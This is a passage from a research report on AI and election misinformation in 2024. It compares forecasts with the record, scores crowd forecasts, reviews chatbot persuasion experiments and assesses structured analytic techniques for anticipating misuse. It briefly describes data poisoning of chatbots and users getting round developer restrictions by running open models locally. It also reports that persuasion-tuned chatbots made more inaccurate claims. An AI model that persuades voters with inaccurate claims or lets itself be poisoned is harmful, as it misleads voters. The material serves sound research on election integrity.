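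Microsoft tracks foreign governments across many platforms. In April 2024, it said in *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* that fears about sophisticated deepfake videos had "not yet been borne out" and that simpler AI audio was more likely to succeed. In its last report before the American vote, *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024), Microsoft described a series of Russian videos about Harris and Walz. One showed Harris apparently making derogatory remarks about Trump, and another accused her of illegal poaching in Zambia. Most received very little attention, but a video with false claims about Walz passed five million views on X within a day. Microsoft did not say whether AI was used in the Walz video.

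In South Africa, too, Microsoft's *Combatting the deceptive use of AI in elections* found reports of deepfakes but none with a high impact.

All of these companies chose to publish something. The signatories of the tech accord had promised transparency, but the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, found that many did not report their progress. Those that did often left key commitments out of their self-assessments.

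### How common were cheap fakes?

People who wanted to mislead voters in 2024 mostly did so without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American education group that catalogued false claims about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024) reports that 6 percent of about 1,000 catalogued falsehoods involved AI. If both figures describe the same collection, cheap fakes made up roughly 40 percent of it, and about half of the falsehoods involved neither AI nor cheap fakes.

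The gap was wider in South Asia. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. These counts include only what fact-checkers examined and recognised, so they may have missed some convincing deepfakes. They would have to have missed a great many to reverse a ratio of 20 to 1.

Some of the cheap fakes were very simple. Somebody slowed down a speech by Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, somebody cut the word "not" from a video in which the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win.

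Others took more effort, including a video that used actors to accuse Harris falsely of involvement in a hit-and-run. CopyCop, a Russian operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516, specialised in staged videos. *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, describes how CopyCop paid actors to pose as journalists or whistleblowers, then spread the interviews through its own websites and social media accounts. FDD judged that CopyCop reached mass audiences more successfully than any other Russian operation against the election.

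But CopyCop's organiser also used AI tools such as ChatGPT to help build more than 160 fake websites, filling them with rewritten articles from real news outlets. A human actor delivered the lie and AI filled the website around it, a division of labour that is lost when each item is counted as either a "deepfake" or a "cheap fake". Ordinary users also mixed AI-generated and other material. Trump shared a set of pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated, but two were photographs of a real supporter.

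For each of the 39 deceptive cases on WIRED's list, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated how much it would have cost to make the same content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video on the list was made with a hired actor and no AI. They conclude that AI made little difference to what deceivers could do.

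This argument is convincing for governments and well-funded campaigns, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but less so for the private individuals who, by the Turing Institute's account, made most of the viral fakes in Britain. Few people would hire a voice actor to play a joke on a politician, but many will type a sentence into a free tool. Stockwell argues that AI has widened the range of people who produce realistic falsehoods, from foreign states to influencers and ordinary voters. Both claims can be true, since AI may have changed who makes the fakes more than what the fakes can achieve.

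### Why the figures on harm differ

IPIE classed 69 percent of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found deceptive intent in 50 percent of theirs. The databases contain different cases and, more importantly, use different criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan judged the maker's intent, while IPIE recorded whether an incident was "portrayed as having a harmful role in the election", which depends partly on how journalists wrote about it. Journalists also have more reason to report a faked confession than a well-translated leaflet, so a database built from news reports probably overrepresents harmful cases.

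The companies and the Turing Institute applied tests of their own:

| Source | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Did somebody intend to deceive? | Yes, in 39 of 78 cases |
| IPIE | Did the incident have a harmful role, as described? | Yes, in 69 percent of 215 incidents |
| Anthropic | Did a user break the company's election rules? | About 100 enforcement actions |
| OpenAI | How much impact did the operation have? | Category Two of six, for all four election networks |
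| Stockwell | Did AI falsehoods meaningfully affect a result? | No conclusive evidence |

Whether a case counts as misuse can depend on whether the test is deception, illegality or harm. The New Hampshire call was plainly deceptive and broke the law, yet nobody has shown that it kept voters at home. A pornographic fake may deceive no one and still seriously harm its target. Prabowo's avatar would not count as misuse under a test of deception, but an Indonesian who thinks voters should have heard more about his military record could reasonably call it harmful.

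Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, combined the data of two prominent trackers and, rather than giving a single verdict, sorted the uses of AI into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They also considered whether the communicator was authentic and whether the content was correct. One does not guarantee the other. Prabowo's campaign was open about whom it was promoting, whereas CopyCop could have put an accurate article on a website that gave false information about who ran it.

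### What the counts leave out

Encrypted messaging is the most obvious gap in the record. The Brennan Center notes that the design of apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram limits oversight, even though more people are getting their news there. It also notes that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became clear only years later. Phone calls are similarly hard to study, because researchers searching social media will find a call only if a recipient reports it.

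Campaigns have little reason to disclose how they use AI. The *AI Democracy Initiative*, a project of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) that studied incidents in six countries, names this as one of its central difficulties. Stockwell observes that fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch local elections, and that voters may be more open-minded about the candidates. A fake in a council race could therefore do more damage than one in a presidential campaign and never be recorded in a database.

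AI-written text is even harder to count. A former influencer told Daepp and Ness that fact-checkers notice when many accounts paste the same message but not when AI rewords it for each account. In Britain, CopyCop's articles were recognizable as AI-written because many still contained the instructions that the operators had typed into the chatbot. Deleting those lines would have made the operators much harder to catch. FDD accepts that researchers may have missed more sophisticated operations.

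No one can tell from these counts how many votes AI changed. In one survey that Gilbert + Tobin cite, 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But people may not know what influenced them, and the Turing Institute's tracking of three prominent deepfakes suggests that the effect was more complicated. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views, and the video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it.

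A second fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three of the ten most influential accounts that spread it belonged to American news organisations and a fourth to a fact-checker. These four reported that it was false, but in doing so showed it to more people.

The institute's researchers inferred that the deepfakes mostly reinforced what viewers already believed. That is plausible, but data on who shared a video does not show what the millions who watched it without sharing thought. Measuring the effect on votes would require comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and the counts don't include that comparison.

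## How well did the predictions match the record, and why did they miss?

Forecasters correctly named most of the forms that AI misuse took in 2024. Those who expected it to be widespread and powerful mostly overestimated how common it would be, and nobody has shown that it had the effects they feared. The Munich Security Conference judged that, through September 2024, AI tactics in disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected".

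Some forecasters had expected something like this. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, wrote in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* that AI would escalate existing threats but was unlikely to create new kinds of threat. The Information, in an undated list of predictions for the American election, thought an AI "apocalypse" unlikely and expected fake audio to cause far more disruption than fake photos or videos.

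The table scores the more definite predictions, with a dash where the forecaster made no definite claim.

| Prediction | Form | Actor | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum: false content from home and abroad will "likely" overwhelm platforms | Hit | Hit | Probable false alarm | Too hedged to score |
| OpenAI: deepfakes, influence operations at scale, voter deterrence | Hit | — | False alarm for influence operations | — |
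| Tech accord: fake audio, video and images | Hit, but omitted AI-written text | — | — | Too hedged to score |
| Miles Taylor: a deepfake video could be the "October surprise" | Hit | — | — | False alarm |
| Julius van de Laar: cloned-voice robocalls in a few counties | Hit, but after the first case | — | Unknown | Untestable |
| The Information: fake audio will disrupt more than images or video | Hit | — | — | Unproven |
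| Protect Democracy: old threats escalate, no new kinds | Mostly right | — | Unmeasured | — |
| Kapoor and Narayanan: many more deepfakes, little added by AI | Hit | — | Probable hit | Consistent with the record |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: little extra consumption, modest effects | — | — | Consistent with the record | Consistent with the record |

This supports the hypothesis that forecasters predicted the form of misuse well but its scale and effect poorly, though only for alarmed forecasters. The sceptics did reasonably well on all three, but their task was easier because their predictions were so hard to disprove.

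The forms of misuse were also easy to predict correctly, because some of them had already appeared. The fake Slovak audio appeared in September 2023, before OpenAI, Anthropic or the signatories of the tech accord published their lists. Van de Laar warned about cloned-voice robocalls three months after New Hampshire voters received one.

People had been predicting political deepfakes for years, too. In *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, Metaculus asked whether a deepfake about a candidate in the 2018 elections would get two million views. Forecasters gave it a 20 percent chance, and it didn't happen. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, recall similar fears before the 2020 American election. A warning repeated before every election will probably come true eventually, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the form of misuse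 deserves much more credit if they also get the year right.

Few forecasters predicted who would misuse AI, although a specific prediction might have been most useful there. Candidates and parties were responsible for more of the incidents in IPIE's database than foreign actors were, and members of the public made most of the viral fakes in Britain. A team that watched only foreign intelligence services would have missed both groups.

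### What defenders expected and what creators did

Daepp and Ness's research in Taiwan and India compared expectations with practice more directly. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 72 people. The interviewees in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, while those in India also included "creators", such as political consultants, influencers and advertisers.

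Defenders in both places had expected people to use AI mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw relatively few of these and many other uses. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said that Indians had used deepfakes only to reach voters and make political memes.

Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal flattered its subject. They use "deepfake" only for derogatory portrayals in which the use of AI is hidden, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

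| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | Soft fake: Narendra Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper | Authorised fake: a candidate's speech dubbed into another language |
| **Derogatory** | Deep roast: opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfake: a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

Most public warnings concerned the bottom right-hand corner. Prabowo's cartoon avatars in Indonesia belong in the top left, as do many of the memes that supporters made. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian consultant, said his team had made a flattering image of a candidate look like a cartoon so that nobody would take it for a photograph. He said people who accepted the message did not care whether the picture was real. Those viewers would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label.

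Whether forecasters of misuse should have predicted such images is debatable. A flattering cartoon may harm nobody, but it can break a developer's rules, and OpenAI had foreseen political campaigning well enough to ban it. The company's list was better here than most newspaper warnings, although OpenAI had not predicted that so much of the campaigning would be openly artificial.

Defenders in Taiwan worried more about volume than about any single fake. Before the election, a mistranslated government alert reported a missile launch when China had launched a satellite, and a flurry of AI-reworded posts followed. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared this flooding to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. OpenAI's warning about influence operations covered this tactic, but the tech accord didn't because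 it left out text.

The interviews are an imperfect test of foresight. The researchers were in Taiwan from December 2023 to January 2024, around the vote, but they reached India only as its election ended, when hindsight may have changed how people remembered their expectations. They interviewed no creators in Taiwan. The Indian creators, many of whom depend on their reputations for a living, had good reason to describe themselves as scrupulous.

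### The crowd forecasts

A forecast with a probability can receive a more exact score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1. Somebody who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores.

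Metaculus has now resolved its question about Meta as No, so all three of its questions about 2024 have answers. The crowd's last forecast on the Meta question was 66 percent, a squared error of (0.66 − 0)² = 0.4356. Because last-day forecasts make the crowd look more accurate than it was on the other two questions, the table also gives the constant forecast that would have earned the same Metaculus score over each question's whole life. For the Meta question, the score of −83.7 corresponds to a constant forecast of 72 percent.

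| Question | Last forecast | Brier score | Equivalent steady forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Meta report an AI-driven network aimed at the US election? | 66% | 0.4356 | 72% | 0.52 |
| Will a G20 politician blame a defeat on a deepfake? | 1% | 0.0001 | 65% | 0.42 |
| Will people widely attribute an attack on G20 voting systems to AI? | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 7% | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.145 | | 0.32 |

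Measured by average Brier score, the crowd's final forecasts were better than a constant forecast of 50 percent, but its forecasts over the whole period were worse. Both averages cover the same people and the same three events. Any report of a Brier score should therefore include when the forecasts were made.

The ambiguous wording of the question about Meta may also explain part of the crowd's error. A forecaster who correctly foresaw limited use of generative AI, but thought it would count as "AI-driven", would still have scored badly.

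The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave 16 percent to a similar question about Meta's reports for 2023, which also resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.0256. But a handful of questions like these is too few to judge the forecasters' skill. Even if 66 percent was the right probability for the other Meta question, the answer would still be No about one time in three. An analyst would need roughly 140 such questions to test whether events that a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time or only 60 percent, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of wrongly rejecting the forecaster and an 80 percent chance of catching the error). The questions would also have to be independent, but these all depended on what people did with the same technology at about the same time.

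Every one of these questions also resolved No, so somebody who knew nothing about AI could have scored perfectly by answering 0 percent each time. A useful set of questions needs some that resolve Yes, and the New Hampshire call would have been a good subject for one if anybody had asked about it in time.

### Why AI did less than people feared

Researchers have offered several explanations for the limited impact of AI in 2024. These mostly explain different things, though they are often presented as rivals. For example, the reason a fake didn't change votes may not explain why people made so few fakes.

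In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay emphasise how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people. They cite Kalla and Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on which candidate people chose. The average effect in nine new experiments by the same researchers was also zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

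This is strong evidence that one more misleading video will usually change few votes. It does not explain why there were few misleading videos, because the difficulty of persuading voters clearly doesn't stop people from trying. Candidates and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. That difficulty also doesn't protect anyone from a message that gives the wrong date for an election, which can lose a candidate a vote without changing the voter's opinion.

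The argument that distribution is the bottleneck fits the influence operations that OpenAI found, whose posts mostly attracted little attention. It fits less well when the person sharing a fake already has an audience, as Elon Musk did when he shared the parody video of Harris. In India, Daepp and colleagues found a grey market for distribution, in which campaigns hired influencers, paid content farms for posts and messaged voters directly on encrypted apps. Distribution seems to have been a serious obstacle for unknown accounts but a fairly minor expense for established campaigns.

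Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, also accept the argument that demand limits the spread of misinformation. They add that successful misinformation mainly reaches people who already agree with it. The Turing Institute's finding that the Harris parody spread through right-leaning accounts is consistent with this. Kapoor and Narayanan limit the argument mostly to polarised, close races in which voters already have all the misinformation they want. The argument also seems weaker for breaking news. When a missile alert arrives, everybody wants to know what has happened, and there are no existing stories, true or false, to meet that demand.

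Another explanation for the small number of deepfakes is that cheap fakes were good enough. People who wanted to mislead voters used them far more often than AI. This is little reassurance to anyone worried about deception in general, because it implies that the deceivers simply used something else. Cheap fakes can also replace only some uses of AI. An editor can slow down a video of a speech without AI, but can't easily write a thousand different comments in a language they don't speak. Daepp and colleagues found that AI's main advantages were in tasks that are hard to do without it: working across languages, turning text into video and avoiding detection.

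They themselves put more weight on legal and reputational risks. An Indian influencer said his arrest had made him more careful about the accuracy of his posts. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began adding visible watermarks after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused an outcry. A man who runs a social media marketing firm said he would stop getting work if people in his small industry caught him doing something shady.

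Fear of being caught, unlike the other explanations, accounts for why creators so often made their use of AI obvious. It also explains why sexual deepfakes and scam adverts spread widely while political deepfakes remained rare. Scammers are already breaking the law and don't need a good reputation, so using AI adds little to their risk. But this explanation does not apply to foreign states and anonymous troll groups, which have little to fear from an Indian court. If their deepfakes also achieved little, something else must have limited them, and the most likely causes are weak distribution and resistant audiences.

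### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

The forecasters may also have been right about the danger, and people may have acted on their warnings. Poynter (2024) reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls within days of the New Hampshire call, that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and that a federal agency gave election officials an "AI toolkit". Meta credited its own safeguards, saying that its existing policies "proved sufficient to reduce the risk" (The Washington Times, 2024).

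A warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts is called self-defeating. It is hard to score because the forecaster is predicting what would happen if nobody acted. Suppose an analyst says that a fake recording has a 40 percent chance of disrupting an election if broadcasters don't prepare, and a 10 percent chance if they do. The broadcasters prepare and nothing happens. That outcome tests only the 10 percent estimate, so it can't show whether the 40 percent estimate was accurate or alarmist. Most of the warnings about 2024 didn't distinguish between what would happen with and without preparation.

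Either account would explain the low impact, so deciding between them requires other evidence. One source is the thirty-four American states that, by Poynter's count, had not passed a law. If the laws prevented much harm, those states should have had more deceptive AI content than the other sixteen, after allowing for how closely contested their races were. A second source is a comparison between tools. Developers' restrictions do not bind people who run openly available models on their own computers. If those models produced many effective deepfakes while the commercial ones did not, the restrictions probably mattered.

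Some evidence suggests that AI developers did not play a large role in limiting deepfakes. Technologists in India told Daepp and colleagues that they got around restrictions by running open models locally, yet hidden, derogatory deepfakes were uncommon there. But the same interviews include a small success for safeguards. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, after it began charging a fee. The fee was only a dollar a month, but paying it linked the clone to an identifiable account.

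Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, offer a further test because restrictions on AI don't stop them. If cheap fakes had swung elections in 2024 and deepfakes had not, the restrictions would look important. As far as anyone can tell, cheap fakes didn't swing any either, which suggests that voters are hard to move by either means. Platforms could provide better evidence of whether the restrictions mattered by publishing what they blocked and why they thought the user meant to deceive, which Meta's count of refused image requests doesn't show.

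The two accounts also overlap, because if creators held back for fear of prosecution, laws were part of the reason for the low impact. The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, which draws on a tracker of American news coverage from January 2024, instead credits people's ability to think critically and democracies' existing ways of correcting false information. Those would have existed without any warning about AI. The safeguards probably helped a little, particularly against identifiable people in the country concerned, but they were so easy to avoid that they are unlikely to have prevented a catastrophe.

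### Do these reasons still hold?

The persuasion research that Simon and Altay cite mostly concerns adverts and campaign contact. Since 2024, researchers have also tested chatbots that argue with one person at a time, and two large studies of these appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025.

In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale of support. About a third of the shift remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on existing supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the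 pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after roughly six minutes.

The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland and got similar results. They also ran one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects exceeded 10 points. The larger effects make sense, because most people have firmer views about Donald Trump than about psychedelics. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

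A gain in these points doesn't necessarily change a vote, since somebody who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and they had agreed to take part.

The *Science* study was much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted agreement by almost 12 percentage points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word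 message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring AI's arguments to each voter, which many forecasters had feared, added less than half a point to their effect on average. Providing a lot of information worked better. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims that checkers rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. When the researchers combined the most persuasive choice of model, training and instructions, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate.

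The team also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small open model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's restrictions on its largest models alone would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a determined propagandist.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points. Among people who began by opposing the position they heard, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

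The researchers then slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about 50 words, compared with its normal average of 294, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that it won mainly by supplying more material in the same time. People in a paid study have a reason to read such long replies about policy, but it is far from clear that voters would do so without being paid.

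*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This agrees with the *Science* study about tailoring but not about conversation, where the *Science* study probably deserves more weight because it was much larger. People also seem to be less persuaded by a chatbot they think is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026).

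Together, the experiments weaken the claim that persuasion is hard, at least once someone is arguing with a chatbot. Campaigns would still have to get people to do that. Suppose a campaign got 2 percent of voters to have a conversation that moved each of them by 3 points, and a third of the effect lasted until election day. The average shift across the electorate would be 0.02 × 3 × ⅓, or 0.02 points on the 100-point scale.

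Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, writes that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. A propagandist who could influence the answers would not need to build an audience, because voters start these conversations themselves. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, a review for the Alan Turing Institute published that November, describes attempts to do this through data poisoning, which means planting false material where a chatbot will learn from it or find it. Almost none of the public predictions for 2024 mentioned this possibility.

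Stockwell's review of 2025, a year with more than 100 national elections, describes AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to change results by lowering turnout, and disinformation sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. These forms of misuse are mostly familiar, so the 2024 forecasts would have predicted them well in 2025 too. He also reports that some political parties were making the misuse worse. This is a problem for the argument that parties hold back to protect their reputations, because fear of embarrassment restrains a party only while its voters find the behaviour embarrassing.

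### Whether to relax

Several researchers have warned against taking too much comfort from the 2024 elections. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, write that the year's success "should not be mistaken for stability". The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* says the worst cases did not occur but predicts greater effects in future. Stockwell told Carter, in *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats*, that the lack of evidence that AI had changed a result should reassure people, but that "there can be no complacency".

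Even a year in which AI decided no elections would be consistent with a small risk per election. IPIE counted 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. If each had the same independent 6 percent chance of being decided by AI, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that AI decided none of them (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even if AI decided none, the record rules out a very high risk but can't distinguish a 3 percent risk from one of practically zero. At 3 percent, AI would decide about three of every 100 national elections. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which the persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt.

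However, Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that preoccupation with AI can distract from larger threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement and the intimidation of officials, and that alarming stories about AI may reduce trust in democracy. This is a good argument against spending heavily on deepfake detectors alone, but a much weaker one against helping election officials quickly correct a false polling date, which is worth doing whether or not the false date came from an AI system.

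## Do structured analytic techniques help to identify unseen misuse?

Structured analytic techniques are written procedures that make analysts state their assumptions and consider alternatives. Intelligence agencies have used them for decades, and an AI company could use them to find candidate misuses, the step that Goldstein and Sastry call Stage 0. Some of the techniques probably help people think of more possibilities. There is little evidence that they help people judge which possibilities are likely, and apparently nobody has tested whether they would help an AI company anticipate a misuse that later occurred.

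### Origins and target biases

Much of this work goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for use inside the agency between 1978 and 1986. American agencies adopted the techniques more widely after wrongly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents twelve of the techniques.

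*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 evaluation by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, lists the main biases that the techniques are meant to reduce. Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first important piece of information, and groupthink means preferring agreement to argument. Mirror-imaging means assuming that foreign leaders would behave as the analyst's own leaders would.

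Mirror-imaging is a particular danger for anyone trying to imagine another person's plans. In 1977, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts tended to dismiss it because they could think of no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful to South Africa, but the country went on to build several.

People who study disinformation can make a similar mistake by making the reasonable assumption that propagandists want to avoid fact-checkers. FDD describes a Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that wrote to fact-checkers and journalists asking them to investigate its own false claims. The operators wanted to use up the fact-checkers' time and have the claims repeated in the debunking. Their posts attracted little genuine interest on social media, but fact-checking organisations spread the claims more than 250 times. The campaign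 also used AI voice-overs, including an imitation of the FBI director. An analyst who asked only how AI might help a lie escape detection would have missed this use of it.

### Questioning assumptions

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down a conclusion they already hold and list everything that must be true for it to be correct, including assumptions nobody has stated. They ask why each assumption must be true and when it might not be. They then keep only those the conclusion depends on and note what would show each one to be false.

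OpenAI's early cap on the length of GPT-3's output is a good test case for this. The cap made sense only if propagandists wanted long articles and couldn't make them by joining short passages. A check would probably have shown within minutes that the second assumption was weak. The first was harder to settle, because OpenAI later doubted it, yet in 2024 an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write long articles as well as short comments.

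Artner and colleagues found one CIA paper that rested largely on such a check. The paper weighed the evidence for and against four assumptions and considered what would follow if each was wrong. It also looked for signs that any of them had stopped being true. This last step seems especially useful for AI, because an assumption about what a model can't do may have been safe last year but already be out of date.

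People can't list assumptions they haven't noticed. At least one CIA office dealt with this by having three analysts from other branches review each report, because an author's close colleagues were likely to share the author's assumptions. An AI company could similarly show its list of assumptions to a political consultant or a telephone marketer.

### Comparing hypotheses

Heuer designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from choosing a favourite explanation and then collecting support for it. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

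1. A group with different backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses.
2. The analysts list the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't.
3. They build a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and take one row at a time to see which evidence distinguishes between hypotheses.
4. They reword the hypotheses where necessary and delete evidence that fits all of them equally well.
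5. They work down each column and try to disprove each hypothesis.
6. They ask how the conclusion would change if a crucial item of evidence was wrong.
7. They report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. They name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Suppose an analyst at a voice-cloning company uses this method in December 2023, a month before the New Hampshire calls. The analyst asks how a local campaign with little money would use the company's tool. In the matrix below, a plus means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, and a minus means it is inconsistent. The evidence is invented.

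| Evidence | Fake confession by the rival | Calls telling the rival's voters to stay at home | Calls in the candidate's own voice | No use of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of both candidates' speeches are online | + | + | + | + |
| The campaign has few followers and can't afford adverts | − | + | + | + |
| Its staff are well known locally and fear prosecution | − | − | + | + |
| It has its own supporters' phone numbers but not the rival's | + | − | + | + |
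| It has too few volunteers to phone those supporters | + | + | + | − |
| **Number of minuses** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The recorded speeches make cloning easy, but they fit every column, so the analyst deletes that row. The remaining evidence favours calls in the candidate's own voice. To test this conclusion, the analyst might suppose that the campaign hires an anonymous contractor abroad who doesn't fear prosecution. Without the row on fear of prosecution, both deceptive uses have one minus, the same as no use at all. The company should therefore find out whether customers can hide who they are.

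Heuer intended the count as a rough guide, since some evidence matters much more than the rest. The count also ignores how common each behaviour was beforehand. Suppose past experience suggests a 10 percent chance that the campaign will make calls in the candidate's own voice and an 80 percent chance that it won't use the tool. If the shortage of volunteers is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, the odds of calls against no use are still 0.1 × 3 to 0.8, or 3 to 8. The campaign would probably not use the tool, although that hypothesis has more minuses.

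The example matches what happened in 2024, when candidates in India used cloned voices to phone voters, but anyone writing after the event can easily invent evidence that points the right way. The matrix also has no column for the person who arranged the New Hampshire calls, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's challengers and said he had acted on his own. More evidence about the campaign would not have revealed him, so somebody would have had to think of him in the first step.

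This method has a more basic problem when applied to misuse. Intelligence analysts often need to know which one of several explanations is true. An AI company has thousands of customers, who between them may do everything listed in the matrix. The company needs to know which harmful uses are worth preparing for, even if the most likely use is harmless. The method is probably better suited to working out who is behind a suspicious account than to predicting what all customers will do.

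### Working backwards and outwards

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the exercise, had each person write down reasons alone before the group discussed them, so that the first speaker wouldn't set the direction. An AI company might ask its staff to imagine that it is the day after an election and the company's voice tool has caused a national scandal. One person might write that a supporter made an obvious parody and somebody else reposted it without its label. Another might write that a caller imitating a local election official's voice gave people the wrong polling place.

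Artner and colleagues describe a similar exercise at the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American government. Analysts from several agencies imagined that a harmful event had happened and worked out its possible causes, timing, actors and methods. They deliberately did not estimate how likely the event was. This seems sensible, because arguing early about likelihood can discourage people from suggesting anything strange.

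Indicators are observable signs that analysts choose in advance and check regularly. In the voice-cloning case, one might be a sudden increase in new accounts that upload the same politician's voice. A useful indicator has to help analysts distinguish between hypotheses. A general rise in election-related use would occur whether customers were making honest adverts or fake confessions, so it wouldn't help much.

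Indicators are better for watching a known threat than for discovering a new one. Artner and colleagues point out that analysts base them on historical precedents, which may not apply to a sudden change. People also disregard indicators. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack and found that officials kept their beliefs about the enemy's strategy whenever signs of an attack contradicted them. A company that is sure its customers are marketers may likewise explain away the odd accounts.

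The futures wheel is the most open-ended of the five techniques. Participants put one change in the centre of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. If the change is free voice cloning, one answer is that campaigns phone every voter in the candidate's voice. Voters might then stop believing that any recorded call is genuine. In the third round, somebody might realise that voters would also ignore a real call from election officials about a polling place that had moved.

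A chain like this can reveal a harm that nobody would have thought of directly, but it can also seem more likely than it is. If each of three steps has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 12.5 percent chance of happening. The wheel includes no way to correct for this.
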